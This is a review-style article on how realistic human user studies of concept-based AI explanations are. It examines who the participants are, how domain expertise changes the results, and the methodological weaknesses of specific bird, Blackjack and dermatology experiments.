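# Ecological validity of human studies of concept explanations: participants, domains and tasks

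## What concept explanations are and what makes a study of them realistic

A concept explanation explains an AI model's output in terms of attributes that people can name, such as "white throat" for a bird or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray. Researchers propose these explanations to help people check a model's predictions and correct its mistakes, especially in fields like medicine, where errors can have serious consequences. Researchers test whether people make better decisions with the explanations in user studies, where participants work with a model and its explanations. How well the results apply to doctors, for example, depends partly on how closely the study's participants, tasks and setting resemble doctors and their work. Researchers call this resemblance ecological validity.

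### A sparrow, its concepts and a correction

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface, built for an experiment on bird identification, that shows users which concepts a model detected in a photograph and lets them correct errors. For example, the model labels a photograph of a small brown bird a Savannah sparrow. Below the photograph are six boxes, one for each concept. The boxes for "striped chest", "white throat" and "warm-coloured chest" are blue because the model detected those concepts, while the boxes for "warm-coloured eyebrow", "plain sides" and "crested head" are grey. When the user sees no stripes on the bird's chest and clicks the "striped chest" box, it turns grey and the label changes to Le Conte's sparrow.

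The model behind it is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design for modern neural networks. A CBM computes its label in two steps. A function g takes the input x, here the photograph, and predicts a value for each concept. A function f then computes the label y from those values alone, so y = f(g(x)). The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because the photograph can affect the label only through them.

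In an intervention, a user changes a concept value that the model predicted, and f recomputes the label. Bogani and colleagues used a linear f with no constant term and coded a concept as +1 when present and −1 when absent, which makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The table shows three of the six concepts, with invented weights. Positive weights count towards Savannah sparrow and negative weights towards Le Conte's.

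| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Weight × value | Value after the click | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured chest | −1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| White throat | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Striped chest | +2.0 | +1 | +2.0 | −1 | −2.0 |
| Sum | | | +0.9 | | −3.1 |

The label is Savannah sparrow if the sum is zero or more. The logistic function converts a sum of +0.9 to a 71% chance of Savannah sparrow and a sum of −3.1 to a 4% chance. If the user had switched off "white throat" instead, the sum would have fallen only to +0.1 and the label would have stayed the same. In the actual system, g can also output values between −1 and +1, depending on how strongly it detects a concept, so two birds with identical boxes can receive different labels. A click always moves the value to the opposite extreme.

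An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so it helps only to the extent that the model's concept of a bird's "striped chest" matches what a person means by the words. Koh and colleagues trained one version of an x-ray model with too much emphasis on getting the label right and too little on the concepts, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its concept values with the true ones. A related fault is leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information about the input and f comes to rely on it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leakage makes the concepts harder to interpret and interventions less effective.

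Two other forms of concept explanation are common. The first scores concepts after training, for a model that never used named concepts. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) uses example images of "striped" to measure how sensitive a network's "zebra" output is to that concept. The second uses prototype image parts. The system in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) matches parts of a bird, such as its head and wing bars, to patches from training photographs of a known species.

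### The choices in a user study

To test such explanations on people, researchers have to choose the participants, domain, task, duration, comparison and measures. For the bird experiment, Bogani and colleagues recruited native English speakers from the UK through Prolific, an online platform for paid participants (crowdworkers). Participants saw three example photographs of each sparrow species, then sorted ten new photographs by species without learning whether their answers were right. One group worked without AI, one saw the model's label alone, one saw the label with the concepts, and one could also change the concepts. The researchers measured the share of correct answers, the participants' confidence and, for the groups with AI, their trust in the model.

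The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of participants. If a study compares only a group given explanations with a group given no AI, any gain may come entirely from the AI's predicted label. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of dermatology clinicians in which every participant had both concepts and interventions. Bogani and colleagues correctly object that such a design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having AI support.

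### Three questions about validity

Internal validity concerns whether the explanation, rather than something else, caused the difference a study measured. In the bird experiment, participants classified 73% of the photographs correctly without AI and 83% with concepts they could change. Bogani and colleagues assigned the first 400 recruits to groups at random, the standard protection against other causes. But 196 people failed an attention check and were excluded from the analysis, 130 of them from the group without AI. To fill the gaps, the researchers placed the last 151 recruits in whichever groups were short. The results held among the first 400 alone, so this non-random assignment does not explain them, but the exclusions could still have affected them. Because the group without AI lost more people to the attention check, those who remained in it may have been more careful than participants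 in the other groups, in which case the measured benefit is, if anything, too small.

Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers AI trials in general, not explanations specifically, warns against narrow measures that are easy to score but miss the ability in question. Trust is hard to measure because a user may trust the concepts a system detects but doubt its final label. Bogani and colleagues used a questionnaire with items such as "I am wary of the system", and they note that the answers mix these two kinds of trust.

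Ecological validity here means how closely a study's participants, materials, task and setting resemble those to which its conclusions are applied. Researchers sometimes sacrifice it to improve internal validity. In a companion experiment, Bogani and colleagues had people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with the senders' addresses removed. A suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud, but it was not among the model's six concepts, so participants who relied on it could have ignored the explanations. Removing the addresses made the comparison between groups cleaner but made the task less like reading one's own email. The researchers stated that they were not aiming for a realistic email task.

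Some authors use "ecological validity" and "external validity" interchangeably, but external validity is broader. It means that a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. A study's resemblance to real conditions is one reason to expect this, though results from an artificial task may also generalize, and results from a realistic study in one hospital may not hold in another.

### Brunswik's term and the trouble with "real-world"

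The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century, used it differently, to mean the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and the thing it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin and posture. The more closely one of these cues correlates with actual age, the higher its ecological validity. A striped chest has ecological validity in this sense as a cue to the Savannah sparrow.

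Brunswik worried that experiments distort these correlations. In the learning experiments of the time, a rat might find food always behind the black door and never behind the white one, while cues in nature are usually right only some of the time. The same worry applies to bird studies. When Koh and colleagues prepared CUB, a widely used set of labelled bird photographs, they gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. Where two species differ on an attribute, that attribute then always tells them apart, whereas a user in the field would have less dependable cues. Bogani and colleagues also trained on species-level annotations, and when they fed the annotated concept values to f, it labelled all 59 test photographs of the two sparrows correctly.

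Brunswik called the remedy representative design. Researchers should first define the people and situations they want to generalise to, then sample from both. Later writers merged this idea with ecological validity, and "ecologically valid" came to mean "like real life". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, object that researchers now use the phrase to dismiss experiments without defining it or giving any criteria. They describe a late nineteenth-century dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. A critic, Mills, complained that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had identified no concrete defect in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Brunswik's former student Hammond was harsher, calling "real world" and "real life" "low-grade escape mechanisms" because they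 let writers avoid specifying the conditions that matter.

The objection is sound against loose uses of the term, but it is much weaker once researchers specify which users and which decision a study is meant to be valid for. The bird experiment comes fairly close to the situation of a beginner who has a few reference pictures and must choose between two similar species. It is far from that of a dermatologist deciding whether a patient's mole needs removing, who has years of training and many possible diagnoses to weigh. A laboratory can also be a suitable setting. Holleman and colleagues cite an example from the developmental psychologist Bronfenbrenner, in which an unfamiliar laboratory room may serve very well for studying how children react to a strange situation but poorly for studying how they behave at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*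 says researchers should state the population, task, organisational context and AI system for which they expect their findings to hold.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the most widely used scheme for sorting evaluations. The scheme covers every kind of explanation and has three levels, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

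Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead measure a formal property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this suitable when earlier human experiments have already validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. The original evidence for interventions comes from this kind of evaluation. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who corrects a model's concepts, but in their tests a program looked up the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error in grading arthritis from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They called their bird results optimistic because the simulation assumed that experts never misidentify a concept, and they wrote that proof of a benefit to radiologists would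 need more careful human studies. Evaluation on generated data has since grown more elaborate. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers synthetic benchmarks for CBMs that cover decision support, meaning help for human experts.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. It is cheaper and draws on a larger pool of participants. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change would alter the output. These are proxy tasks, which stand in for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure.

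Application-grounded evaluation is a test in which the intended users do the intended task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a diagnostic system. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, the help that explanations written by other people give with the same task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, point out that the intended users need not be experts. Their study asked ordinary adults to judge the fat content of meals, a decision ordinary adults make. By the same reasoning, crowdworkers are suitable for testing an email filter but would be poor substitutes for dermatologists.

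Furby and colleagues applied the scheme to their own work. They classed an experiment in which mostly university staff and students played Blackjack as human-grounded, and their skin-disease study as application-grounded. The application-grounded label is fair because the 12 participants were doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each of them judged ten photographs, all showing one of two conditions, with no patient to examine, but Doshi-Velez and Kim also count studies of experts doing a shortened or partial task as application-grounded. Readers can therefore tell from the label who took part and roughly what they did, but not how long they worked, what depended on their answers or what the researchers compared.

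Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of a real task a simpler one must keep for its results to carry over. They imagined using machine learning to look for these features in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Each cell would require a study in a real application, so the table would be expensive to fill. They also hypothesised that these features might include the time a user can spend on an explanation, the user's experience with the task, and whether the user has to judge a single case or understand a model's general behaviour. Researchers could test these hypotheses much more cheaply with human-grounded experiments on simulated tasks. Until the features are known, anyone who applies a result from lay participants to a clinic has to argue that the differences in time, experience and purpose do not matter for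 that result.

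## Who the participants are

Most papers that propose a way of explaining AI models never test it on people. When researchers run a user study, the participants are often students or crowdworkers. How far the results apply to a clinic depends on what these people know, why they signed up and how carefully they answered.

### How many papers test people at all

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how rarely research on AI explanations of any kind includes tests with people. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers and preprints, for English-language work whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI, interpretable machine learning or a close synonym. The search returned 18,254 papers. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as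 "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of these. They set 16 aside as off topic, and found a study with people in 128 and none in 109. The 128 papers with a human study are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The 109 papers mentioned human evaluation or feedback at the start but did not test anyone. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others trained a model on data from people, or compared its output with human labels, but offered no further evidence that anyone understood the explanations.

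The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The second search had no term for "user study" or "participants", so it missed papers that described their experiments only in those words. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 had been among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues allow for such an error and note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Smaller reviews of selected papers give higher figures. Suh and colleagues cite one in which a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested a method on users, and another in which eight of 25 papers on reinforcement learning did. The share varies with the field and the method of counting, but in all of these counts only a minority of papers include human tests.

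Papers that report a test often do not make clear who took part. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not state the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or whether they knew the authors. Many used college students, although the intended users of such tools include cybersecurity experts, pilots and doctors. Suh and colleagues did not count how many papers used students and how many used experts, but list this as a question for later work.

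Some papers did recruit experts, but only two or three each. Suh and colleagues note that experts who are not already working on the tool are hard to find. They also cite earlier evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design, so collaborators may be poor judges of the tool. Two or three collaborators can tell a developer that a concept has the wrong name, but they cannot show how other doctors would respond to it.

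Pičulin and colleagues reached a similar verdict on a larger collection, judging most of the 607 papers to be "of low fidelity to real-world users and application context". They found that most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or a discussion of limitations. Their position paper argues for better user studies, and fidelity is a matter of judgement, so this is weaker evidence than a count of experts would be. Still, it suggests that the problems Suh and colleagues describe extend beyond their 128 papers.

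### Lay people in studies of reliance

Experts are also rare in research on how people make decisions with AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The experiments concern AI advice in general, not concept explanations specifically. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay users or crowdworkers. Sample sizes varied widely, with a mean of 309 participants and a standard deviation of 274.

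About half of the studies acknowledged that their participants were lay people working on tasks outside their expertise or interests. The reviewers coded 45% of the studies as using tasks that were not relevant to what the participants knew. This mismatch is more worrying than the number of lay people, because a lay sample is a weakness when the task requires knowledge that the participants lack. The same coding implies that a little over half of the studies gave people suitable tasks. Many of the tasks came from education, business or leisure, where ordinary adults may well have some relevant experience.

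### Five recent samples

Recent studies of concept explanations draw on similar groups of participants. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge and name concepts its system had found in an image model. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognise the concepts a model had learned without human labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) had people rate descriptions of what single units in a network respond to. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements to check two automatic measures of concept quality. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for finding concepts inside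 language models.

| Study | Who took part | Number | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers in the US | 152, 107 and 158 in three tasks | Rated whether a concept's images belonged together; named concepts in one or two words; rated how closely two concepts were related |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | Raters with little relevant expertise | 100 | Rated descriptions from 1 to 5 for alignment, precision and relevance |
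| De Santis and colleagues | Mostly men, mostly aged 20–29, with mixed expertise | 72 | Found the intruder among five images; picked an image that matched a concept; named concepts |
| Alshami and colleagues | Not described | 45 | Judged whether concepts (60 in all) mixed several meanings |
| Li and colleagues | Computer science students with experience of language-model research | 12 | Searched for concepts with the tool, rated it and gave an interview |

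Of the five, only Li and colleagues report choosing participants for their knowledge. The others include models trained to recognise bird species and, in one case, skin lesions, but none describes a participant group of ornithologists or dermatologists.

La Rosa and Gilpin's results show how this can affect a finding. One of the methods they compared could use only a fixed list of everyday categories. For a network that tells bird species apart, it produced descriptions such as "bird" or "animal", which fit every photograph in the collection. Participants still gave this method the highest score for alignment, 3.83 out of 5, against 3.32 for the researchers' own method. That score is fair, because a description counted as aligned if the thing it named appeared in at least some of the highlighted regions. The precision scores are harder to defend, because participants were supposed to judge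 whether a description was as specific as what the regions showed, yet they gave the fixed-list method 3.22 and the researchers' method, which could name colours and species, 3.27.

La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find the label "bird" hard to penalise. That is plausible, but the same participants did penalise it when they rated relevance, defined as whether a description would help with the task. The fixed list scored 2.59 and La Rosa and Gilpin's method scored 4.30. Lay people could evidently see that "bird" was uninformative once a question drew their attention to the model's purpose. Having experienced birdwatchers rate the precision of the same descriptions would show whether the problem was the participants' knowledge or the wording of the question.

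Alshami and colleagues used participants' judgements as a standard for testing automatic measures. Each question showed five highlighted image regions for a concept, and participants judged whether the concept had one meaning or several. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A measure that compares the visual features of the regions correlated with these judgements at 0.51. Another, which has an AI model describe the regions in words, correlated at only 0.18.

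Researchers who adopt the better measure rely on the judgement of these 45 people each time they apply it to a new model. This is probably harmless for everyday objects, but two skin lesions that look alike to a lay person may be different diseases. Researchers using a measure checked against lay judgements could accept a concept that a dermatologist would split in two. The paper does not state who the 45 people were, so readers cannot tell how far their judgement generalises.

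Li and colleagues came closest to recruiting their intended users. They built their tool for experts on language models, and all 12 participants were students who had taken part in research on such models, including three who had worked on explainability. Each received $20 for four 20-minute phases. Every questionnaire item had an average rating above 4 out of 5. Li and colleagues warn that novices may face difficulties these participants did not, and they call for more varied users and "more ecologically valid analytical tasks".

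### How recruitment affects the answers

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed sum per task. Wittenmayer and colleagues paid $2.00 for a batch of 20 questions, which they expected to take five minutes. That comes to $24 an hour, or $48 an hour for a worker who finishes in half the time. Because payment by the task rewards speed, researchers need a way to detect carelessness.

Wittenmayer and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They also mixed in control questions. In the task on whether a concept's images belonged together, 92 of the 1,000 questions showed images chosen at random. The researchers removed anyone who rated such a set above 3 on the five-point scale.

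These controls screen out only some careless workers. A batch of 20 questions would contain about two controls on average. Someone who clicks at random has a 40% chance of failing each one, so a 36% chance of passing both. Someone who clicks 3 every time always passes. The paper reports that more than 80% of ratings were 3 or higher, but workers who always click 3 would raise that share. The finding that participants rated more than half of the concepts 4 or 5 (mostly or completely consistent) is more trustworthy, because anyone who clicks 4 or 5 throughout fails the controls.

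The experience requirement also has a drawback. A worker with 10,000 approved tasks has probably seen many rating scales and attention checks and knows what leads a researcher to reject work. This experience hardly matters when judging whether pictures belong together, but in a test of how easily people learn a new interface, it could make the interface look easier than a doctor would find it.

Low effort is harder to recognise in experiments on reliance, a concern Raees and Papangelis also raise. A participant who accepts every suggestion to finish sooner produces the same data as one who trusts the AI completely. In most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. A hurried participant may leave the first answer in place, which looks like distrust of the AI.

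Exclusion rates vary widely, even between experiments by the same researchers. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow experiment described earlier (keeping 342 of 551) but only 9% from their email experiment (keeping 363 of 401). Researchers planning a study therefore cannot assume a standard rate of inattention.

The losses in the sparrow experiment were also mostly in the group without AI. Adding participants to groups that fell short explains part of this, because more people then went through the group that lost the most. But random assignment should spread careless people roughly evenly, so the version of the task people received probably affected whether they passed the check. Sorting similar birds without help may have bored them, or the check may have been easier to miss in that version.

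Excluding participants who fail an attention check reduces noise if they would have been careless in any group, but it hides part of the interface's effect if the interface itself affects attention. Clinics also have tired and hurried users, and cannot exclude them. Researchers can show how much the exclusions matter by reporting results both for everyone they assigned to a group and for only those who passed the check.

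People also decide whether to take part. Li and colleagues recruited through campus forums and other online channels, which probably attracted students who were already curious about such tools, and all 12 participants said they would use the tool again. Suh and colleagues worry about participants who have a reason to call a technique good, and they found many evaluations that consisted of little more than a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable. Goodwill can easily change the answer to such a question, but it has less influence on a task with a correct answer. De Santis and colleagues told participants in advance what their study was for, but wanting the researchers to succeed would not have helped participants find the intruder among five images.

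### Participants who ask a chatbot

Participants can now also pass the questions to a language model. Models that accept images can do much of what concept studies ask of crowdworkers, and researchers openly use them for this. Wittenmayer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether named concepts were present in photographs, and GPT-5.5 to judge which of two related concepts was more general. Crowdworkers could do the same without telling anyone, and they have a reason to because they are paid by the task.

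Checks designed to catch careless people offer little protection against this. A set of random images exposes workers who do not look at the pictures, but a model does process them. When Wittenmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 1,000 pairs of concepts, it judged at least one concept to be incoherent in 273 of the pairs, so a model could plausibly reject a random set too.

Tasks with written answers are probably the most vulnerable to chatbot use, because workers can simply paste in a chatbot's reply. In one of their tasks, Wittenmayer and colleagues asked workers to name concepts and measured how close these names were in meaning to the ones their system had assigned. The system chooses its names with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If workers paste in a chatbot's answers, the study compares one AI system with another, and agreement between them doesn't show that people understand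 the concepts. Alshami and colleagues found a weak correlation for the measure based on AI-written descriptions, which is a reason to doubt that such answers can replace human ones. Other steps in that measure, including the way it cuts out the image regions, may also have weakened the correlation.

Experiments on decisions have a different weakness, because participants who are supposed to work without AI can use a chatbot anyway. If many of them showed the photographs in the sparrow experiment to a chatbot, the measured benefit of AI support would probably shrink. Chatbot use would also distort the comparison between a label alone and a label with concepts, because a chatbot can add its own explanation. Supervised sessions make chatbot use much harder. Li and colleagues recorded how their participants used the system and interviewed them afterwards, though few researchers could do that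 with several hundred people.

### When crowdworkers are the right sample

Specialists can be a less valid sample than lay people when a tool is meant for the general public. Security experts testing an email filter, for example, would notice signs of fraud that most customers miss.

Some questions about concepts also require only ordinary perception. Any sighted adult can judge whether five highlighted regions all show wheels, so the number of answers matters more here than expertise. The main model that Wittenmayer and colleagues tested has 8,192 concepts, and their three tasks contained 3,100 questions, each meant for five workers. At ten cents an answer, 15,500 answers cost $1,550 before any platform fees, which would not pay for a panel of specialists to do the same work.

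The argument is weaker when the concepts are technical. De Santis and colleagues also trained their model on magnified images of skin, with 14 types of lesion as the reference concepts. A lay participant could pick the intruder out of five such images by its colour, without knowing whether the other four showed the same disease. A correct answer would usefully show that the concept looks uniform, but a dermatologist might still find the concept meaningless.

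Large samples also make it practical to compare several versions of a system. Bogani and colleagues divided the participants in their sparrow task among four conditions and had about 85 people per condition after exclusions, so they could separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the label. If Furby and colleagues had split their 12 clinicians the same way, each group would have had three people, and one unusually good diagnostician could have determined the result.

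Suh and colleagues argue that researchers should not skip human studies just because a representative sample is hard to assemble. AI researchers routinely measure accuracy on data sets with known biases and gaps, and Suh and colleagues see the limits of a human sample as the same kind of problem. The comparison is reasonable as long as researchers state which conclusions their sample can support. For example, if attentive lay people cannot work out how to correct a concept, doctors may well struggle too. But concepts that make lay people more accurate may not do the same for doctors, who may already know the information the concepts provide.

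## How domain expertise changes the results

Expertise can change how a person uses a concept explanation in three ways. First, an expert knows what the concept names mean. "Scale" in a list of skin concepts refers to flaking, and someone who takes it to mean size will misread the explanation. An expert can also check whether a concept is present. A layperson may learn the definition of an atypical pigment network and still be unable to tell it from a typical one in a photograph, so they cannot correct a model that confuses the two. Finally, an expert usually has their own rule for combining concepts into a decision, and may reject a model's label while agreeing with every concept it detected.

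Experts' vocabulary and trained eye should make an explanation more useful to them, but they may not need it if they already have their own rule for making the decision. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), domain experts rely less on explanations of single cases because they can decide from the raw data, and they care more about how a model works overall. A difference in results between experts and lay people could come from any of these kinds of knowledge, or from something else that differed between the studies.

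### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Furby and colleagues ran an expert study and a lay study with similar interfaces. In both, a CBM suggested a label, and most participants also saw the model's concepts. Many could intervene by moving each concept's slider between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

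The 12 clinicians in the expert study had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. Half of them had saliency maps as well as concepts and sliders. The researchers trained the model on Skincon, a set of skin photographs with 48 concepts chosen by two dermatologists, and kept the 22 concepts that occurred at least 50 times. The model classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten in the study.

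Seven of the 12 experts intervened, making 93 changes across 32 of the 120 judgements. The researchers counted 48 as error corrections, in which the participant moved a slider once, to or near one end of its range. The other 45 were partial or repeated changes, which may have been attempts to see how the model would react. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's label.

Team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions when people decide with the AI's help, was 78.3%. The experts recognised 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the keratoses. Those who intervened did no better than the rest (78.6% against 78.0%). The group with saliency maps scored 81.7% and the group without them 75.0%, but 12 people are too few to establish a difference. The experts were more accurate than the model, which scored 70%, but no group worked unaided or with the label alone, so this may only reflect the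 experts' own knowledge.

In the lay study, 104 people each played 15 games of Blackjack, in which a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. They played the first game without AI. In the other 14, a CBM that had learned from a published strategy guide recommended a move. The CBM's concepts were the total of the player's cards, whether the player had an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card.

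The eight groups averaged 13 people each. Four used an accurate model. The other four used a model that was trained on differently drawn aces and sevens and made more mistakes with the cards in the game. The table shows how often each group chose the best move, with the groups that had sliders split by whether people used them.

| What participants saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
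| Recommended move alone | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with saliency maps: sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with saliency maps: sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Model alone, on test data | 98.9% | 81.3% |

Players who saw the concepts without sliders did better than those who saw only the recommended move (p = 0.042). Using the sliders brought no significant gain overall. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, but players chose whether to use them, so the more careful players may have been the ones who did. All groups did better than the 74.4% that players achieved without AI. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, because the game without AI always came first.

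The paper in the last row of the table gives two sets of task accuracies. Its description of the models reports task accuracies of 98.9% for the accurate model and 81.3% for the inaccurate one, with concept accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%. The results section then gives 99.8% and 96.4% as the task accuracies. This is almost certainly a slip, and it affects how the lay results look. Players agreed with the inaccurate model on 74.6% of moves. If the model had been right 96.4% of the time, they would have been rejecting a lot of good advice, but 74.6% is not far below its real accuracy of 81.3%. Players who corrected this model's concepts also did better than the model does alone on test data, which the wrong figure would hide. With the accurate model, every group would probably have done better by always following the advice.

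### Agreement after an intervention

Furby and colleagues treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust, and on this measure experts and lay people seemed to differ. Experts agreed with the model less often where they had intervened (78.1% against 81.8%), while lay people agreed more often (86.7% against 77.1%). The researchers suggest that the doctors used the model only as a second opinion, whereas lay people may follow it when they are unsure. They consider this a concern if non-experts are given such models.

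The contrast depends on the definition of agreement, which in these figures means matching any label the model displayed, before or after an intervention. A participant who moves sliders until the label changes therefore has more than one chance to match. The skin study had only two possible diagnoses, so a change of label guaranteed a match. The paper also reports agreement with the model's first label alone.

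| Agreement with | Experts, intervened | Experts, did not | Lay people, intervened | Lay people, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any label displayed | 78.1% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| First label only | 65.6% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |

When only first labels are counted, the increase among lay people disappears and the gap among experts grows to 16 points. The paper reports a significant difference for each group, but a simple test on the published percentages reproduces the experts' p-value (0.03) only with first labels and the lay people's (0.041) only with any label. On the any-label measure, the experts' gap is about one judgement out of 32. No single measure shows both experts clearly moving away from the model and lay people clearly moving towards it.

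It is also unclear whether interventions caused the experts' disagreement, since a doctor who already doubts a label has more reason to try the sliders. Furby and colleagues note that the 65.6% is close to the model's 70% accuracy and infer that intervening helped experts trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But similar rates do not show this. If a model is right about seven of ten images, a doctor who agrees with it on seven could be right about as few as four or as many as ten, depending on which labels they accept.

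The studies differed in more than expertise. The doctors had 22 concepts and the players had four. The skin model was wrong about 30% of the images, while the Blackjack models were wrong about 1% and 19% of their test data. The model's error rate alone could explain some of the experts' behaviour. Lay people who had the inaccurate model and sliders, but no saliency maps, agreed with the model's first recommendation less often on moves where they intervened (66.7%) than on other moves (74.8%). The experts showed a similar pattern. Agreement did not drop in this way in the lay group that also had saliency maps.

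The Blackjack players were lay people only in a limited sense. Any adult can understand "total of the player's cards" and check it by adding, though some players lacked a good rule for choosing a move based on the total. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who face concepts they cannot understand or verify, as lay people usually do when they look at a medical explanation.

The interventions do give some evidence of experts' own rules. The doctors' changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but they did not make the model's labels more accurate, whereas Koh and colleagues' simulated interventions did. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs concepts differently from people. With the inaccurate Blackjack model, where the main fault was misread cards, interventions maintained or improved the accuracy of its recommendations. Another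 possible explanation for the doctors' results is that other errors may have remained, because on images where they intervened, they changed only two or three of the 22 concepts on average, often by half the scale or less.

### How experts and lay people rated the explanations

After the task, participants completed the System Causability Scale, a ten-question survey on the quality of explanations. Scores go up to 1, and 0.68 counts as average. The experts' mean score was 0.68 and the lay people's was 0.75. The lay groups that had sliders, as the experts did, scored between 0.74 and 0.76, which leaves the gap unchanged. On the five-point questions, experts gave lower ratings than lay people for how well they understood the explanations (3.73 against 4.18) and whether they received them promptly and efficiently (3.45 against 4.24).

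These ratings are weak evidence that experts are harder to satisfy. Players who saw only the recommended move, with no explanation to rate, still gave scores of 0.74 and 0.71, so their answers may have reflected how easy or pleasant the game was. Within the expert group, ratings rose with self-reported expertise. Those who strongly agreed that they could diagnose skin diseases from images gave a mean score of 0.71, and those who merely agreed gave 0.64. Each group had only a handful of people, but they at least rated the same system on the same task.

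### What novice and expert birdwatchers wanted

Researchers can use interviews to explore why people with different knowledge react differently. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Seven knew little about birds or had recently taken up birdwatching, six had a few years' experience or could identify most local birds, and seven had longer experience or worked with birds. The researchers recorded knowledge of AI separately, so they could distinguish expertise in birds from expertise in AI.

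Participants were generally curious about how the app worked, but only a few, who either worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds, would have made much effort to find out. The keen participants weren't necessarily knowledgeable about birds. Of the three enthusiasts Kim and colleagues single out, two had medium experience and one was a beginner. All three wanted to know how the AI handled hard cases, such as mockingbirds imitating other species. Another beginner preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique".

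Participants at every level of expertise wanted practical help with using the app, such as knowing how confident the AI was and how to take photographs it could identify. Fourteen said they would use explanations to become better at identifying birds themselves: all six people with medium experience, four of the seven novices and four of the seven experts. These remarks come from open interviews, so they do not show how common the wish is in each group, but they do suggest that experts also hope to learn from explanations.

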